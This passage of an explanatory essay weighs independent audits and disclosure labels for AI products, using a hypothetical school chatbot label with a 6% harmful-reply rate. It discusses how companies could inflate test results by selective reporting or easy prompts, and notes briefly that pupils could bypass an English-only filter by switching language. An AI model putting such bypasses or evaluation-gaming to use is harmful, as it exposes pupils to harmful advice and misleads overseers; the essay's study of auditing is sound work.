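Someone also has to choose and pay the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that California passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Auditors who work inside a company for a long time may grow too friendly with its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that people who share an office and Friday drinks find it difficult to criticise each other.

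### Would standard terms be enough?

Gekker and colleagues include a standard taxonomy, an agreed set of terms and definitions, among their priorities for AI security. They suggest maintaining a glossary that records competing definitions where experts disagree. It could give one explanation of each term for the general public and a more technical one for researchers.

Experts consulted for the paper ranked a taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. They ranked specifications for rigorous red teaming second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the priorities, and seven more judged how difficult each would be, so small differences in rank mean little. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits and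 could profit from the recommendations on both.

A school can learn from a definition what kind of activity "red teaming" is, but it needs a specification with a minimum to know how much testing to expect. Europe's rules for testing banks set minimum requirements for who carries out the attacks and how long they last.

The Homework Helper label describes the test and the controls directly, so it doesn't depend on agreed definitions of "red-teamed" or "guardrail". Standard terms are more useful when a school compares products. If another company counts a reply as harmful only when it recommends complete starvation, its 3% may be no better than Homework Helper's 6%.

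### How a good label could fail

A company can make even a precise figure look better than it should. If Homework Helper's maker ran its 400-request test five times and published only the best result, it could expect to report about 4.6% instead of 6%. It could gain far more by choosing easy or familiar requests, since the filters that did best on public prompts in Young's tests did much worse on new ones. Outside auditors could choose the requests instead, but they might also choose badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The same organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

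Disclosure can help attackers. A pupil who reads that the filter works only in English will know to try another language. The company could publish a summary and give the exact exceptions only to schools. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish shortened audit reports and keep the full versions for boards and some regulators. Hiding the exceptions from schools as well would be worse, since pupils would probably discover the weakness anyway and staff wouldn't know to look for it. Other details can be disclosed with little risk. Feffer and colleagues say this of costs, yet they found no complete figure for any of the six exercises they studied.

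Publication may also make testers less candid, and a company that has to publish every failure has a reason to look for fewer of them. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one could reduce how much information people share about weaknesses.

Small firms would find the most thorough checks hard to afford. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. For a firm with 100 schools as customers, that is $3,000 to $6,000 per school. The 100 hours of testing behind the Homework Helper label would cost $200 per school if testers charged $200 an hour. The proposed levels are meant for the largest developers, so a small firm wouldn't need such an audit, but its customers would have to trust a much lighter check. Money can compromise independence even in large investigations.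 According to Stan, one outside inquiry involving OpenAI's models used $400,000 worth of AI processing, on credits that OpenAI had paid for.

Buyers may not read the Homework Helper label, which is about 130 words long and replaces a seven-word sales line. In the private-browsing experiment, many people overestimated their protection even after researchers showed them an explanation. A busy head teacher might notice only "6%" and assume it covers every kind of harm. Putting the 12 expected harmful replies first might help, because a school has to plan for that number.

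An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly show teachers either the old sales line or the new label, then ask how many of 100 requests for dangerous dieting advice would get a harmful reply, and whether anyone had tested for bullying. If the label works, teachers who see it should give estimates closer to six, and more of them should correctly answer the question about bullying. The researchers could also ask how many conversations each teacher plans to check.
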